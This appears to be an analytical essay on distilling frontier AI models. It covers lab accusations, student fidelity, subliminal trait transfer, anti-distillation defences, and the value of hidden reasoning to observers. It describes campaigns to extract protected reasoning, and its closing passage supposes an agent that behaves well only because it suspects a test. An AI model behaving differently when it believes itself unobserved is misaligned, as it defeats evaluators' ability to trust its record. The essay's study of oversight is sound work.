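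According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by Xu, Anthropic compared student models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower. The second score is still high, but some of it may come from abilities the student already had.

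A student can learn even without the teacher's reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. They penalised drift from the students' original behaviour to limit other changes. When later allowed to reason before acting, the students reasoned in their own style but kept what they had learned from the teacher's actions. In some runs, the training data also included short summaries of the teacher's reasoning.

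| Teacher | Student | Test | Success before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7% | 18% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-32B | AppWorld | 12% | 25% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7% | – | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | – | 28% |

In AppWorld, agents carry out everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model, and Kopiczko and colleagues used only what its paid service returns to customers. Hiding the full reasoning makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

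### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

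| Accused laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the laboratory wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. These counts are a poor guide to how much each laboratory learned, because an exchange could be one short question or a step in a long programming task. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, so its own model could learn from Claude's judgements without copying Claude's words.

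Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, account data and other technical records, and in some cases from what other companies had seen. Its post contains no raw records for outsiders to check. The company also used its findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins, since nearly every AI developer uses distillation in some form.

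The US government took the companies' side. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of 23 April that accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI. They also alleged that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model and that Z.AI collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

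In the advisory, the agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic did not release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until September 2025, long after R1 first appeared. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain this, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the advisory's details with caution.

DeepSeek had already denied a related accusation about R1. According to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, a news report in Nature (Gibney, 2025), DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Because models can pick up AI-written text this way, a model's giving a rival's name as its own is weak evidence of deliberate copying.

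On 30 September, OpenAI published a further accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describing an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract its models' private reasoning. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or reached stored user conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

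### Why a capable student can be a poor predictor

Even if every accusation is true, the resulting models may be poor guides to what Claude or GPT will do. The results for AppWorld and SWE-bench measure how often a student completes a task, not how closely it imitates the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves 80% of a set of tasks and its student solves 48%. Their outcomes could match on as many as 68% of tasks, if the student succeeds only where the teacher does, or as few as 28%, if the student solves every task that the teacher fails. Even when their outcomes match, the two may have taken different steps.

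*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found this gap in much smaller networks. Students often gave noticeably different probabilities from their teachers, even when they were large enough to match them perfectly. A major cause was that training failed to find the weights that would have produced a match. The choice of training data also had a large effect on how closely students matched their teachers, and closer matches did not always do better on new data.

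Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a similar problem in language models. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the students' replies were competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tasks the training data did not cover well, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They learned its style much better than its factual accuracy. Students have since learned far more than style, as the AppWorld results show, but their training data still provides little evidence about how the teacher behaves in situations the prompts don't cover.

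A company that distils for capability also has good reasons to make its student a less faithful copy of the teacher. It will want to discard the teacher's mistakes, and it may use many teachers. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 18 models and versions from four American developers that Moonshot allegedly used. If one teacher always retaliates after a betrayal and another never does, a student that learned equally from both might retaliate half the time, and its behaviour would be a poor guide to what either teacher would do.

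Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If so, a model distilled from Claude would answer dangerous requests that Claude refuses, and anyone using it to predict Claude's refusals would be wrong in the cases that matter most.

A copy can also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Switching helps a company that wants the best abilities, but if an observer is trying to predict an agent that still runs on the older model, mixing in replies from the new one would make the copy less accurate.

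An observer can avoid several of these problems by using one teacher, keeping its errors and refusals, and choosing prompts that resemble the situations to be predicted. The observer should then measure fidelity on replies kept out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 such replies are enough to estimate how often the student and teacher agree to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The observer should compare that rate with how often the teacher agrees with itself on the same prompt, which is only 58% of the time for the choice between train and flight.

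The best evidence on how closely one large model can match another is discouraging. In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, extra training examples soon stopped improving GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, although GPT-4o was answering questions about Llama, not imitating it. Kopiczko and colleagues' newer results concern task success, so they do not show how often a current student would choose the same action as its teacher.

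### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also copy traits that nobody can find in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences so that only numbers remained, then trained another copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

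The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the fondness for owls. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the table of slopes that relate the outputs to the weights. One small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The part of this movement that lies along δ is proportional to

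δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²,

which is a square and so can never be negative. Whatever the input is about, the step cannot take the student away from the teacher's change as a whole, and it usually takes the student closer. The calculation covers only a single small step and the overall change, so it does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass across. With a different starting point, the same outputs can require quite different changes to the weights.

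An observer whose target is a fine-tuned version of a public model can therefore download the same base model, train it on the target's replies, and perhaps pick up preferences that the replies never mention. Cloud and colleagues tested only selected traits, so their results do not show how much overall fidelity would improve. A competitor that starts from its own base model can learn that Claude prefers a certain way of organising code if the replies show it, but is unlikely to pick up a preference unrelated to their content.

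### Defences and what they cost

Developers have concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, so the figure covers reasoning, not ordinary replies. It is Anthropic's own estimate and presumably omits extraction that the company failed to notice.

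OpenAI reported a larger drop on a different measure, the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. In its internal tests, this rate was 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. A 0.2% rate could still produce thousands of successes over millions of attempts, so the company also needs to detect organised campaigns. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an approach that combines model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection and enforcement.

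Efforts to prevent distillation also create work for honest customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction on developers who build agents with its newer models. During a long conversation, a developer's software sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back along with the earlier messages. The service now rejects the request if the software has changed those messages, the instructions or the available tools. Many agents make such changes for ordinary reasons, such as to shorten a long history. Their developers must either update the software or let the service drop the reasoning, and dropping it can make Claude write many more tokens. The restriction began with new accounts and covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Users of Anthropic's own apps don't have to do anything.

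Anthropic also runs classifiers that block suspected attempts to extract reasoning. Xu reports that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged customers for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate, so an honest customer can pay for a mistaken refusal. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

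Deliberate distortion is more troubling for an observer. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies that suspect malicious distillation to alter their replies subtly, to make the copied data less useful. If a company wrongly suspected a safety tester, the tester would accurately model a policy that other customers never encounter. Hidden measures can also anger customers. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology in June for launching Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that users could not see, a choice the company called "the wrong tradeoff".

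These defences do little to stop an observer who wants to predict one particular behaviour. A company copying a model's abilities may need millions of exchanges, which makes it conspicuous. But an observer needs only 738 ordinary replies to learn how often the model recommends the train, within five percentage points, and can do so without seeing the model's reasoning.

### What hidden reasoning conceals

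The behaviour that an observer sees already includes the effects of the hidden reasoning. If r is a possible piece of reasoning, a an action and H what the agent has seen, then

P(a | H) = Σ P(r | H) · P(a | H, r),

where the sum covers every possible r. By repeating the same situation, the observer can estimate the left side without seeing anything on the right.

Hidden reasoning conceals what the agent has decided on a particular occasion. Suppose a travel agent program plans in private, chooses the train 70% of the time and always follows its plan. An observer who sees only past bookings can at best predict the train with probability 0.7, while one who could read the plan would be right every time. This advantage disappears once the program opens a railway's website, revealing its choice, but by then it may be too late to stop a harmful action.

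O'Shei objects to the new restrictions for this reason. He argues that an agent's reasoning, though not always reliable, often gives the first sign that the agent has stopped following its instructions, and that customers who can no longer see the reasoning will catch such failures later.

In long conversations, the reasoning also works as a hidden memory. Two agents with the same visible history may act differently because their hidden reasoning differs. An observer might want to replay a conversation with one earlier message changed to see how the agent would have responded. With Claude Fable 5.2, the observer cannot include the later reasoning in the replay, so the agent being tested is missing part of its memory.

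An agent's reasoning can also reveal why it behaves well. One agent might refuse 100 harmful requests because they are harmful, while another refuses the same 100 because it suspects a test. From either record, an observer could conclude with 95% confidence that the agent would comply with fewer than about 3% of similar requests under the same conditions. But the second agent might comply with all of them once it believed the requests were real, and an observer might have no warning of this except in its private reasoning.
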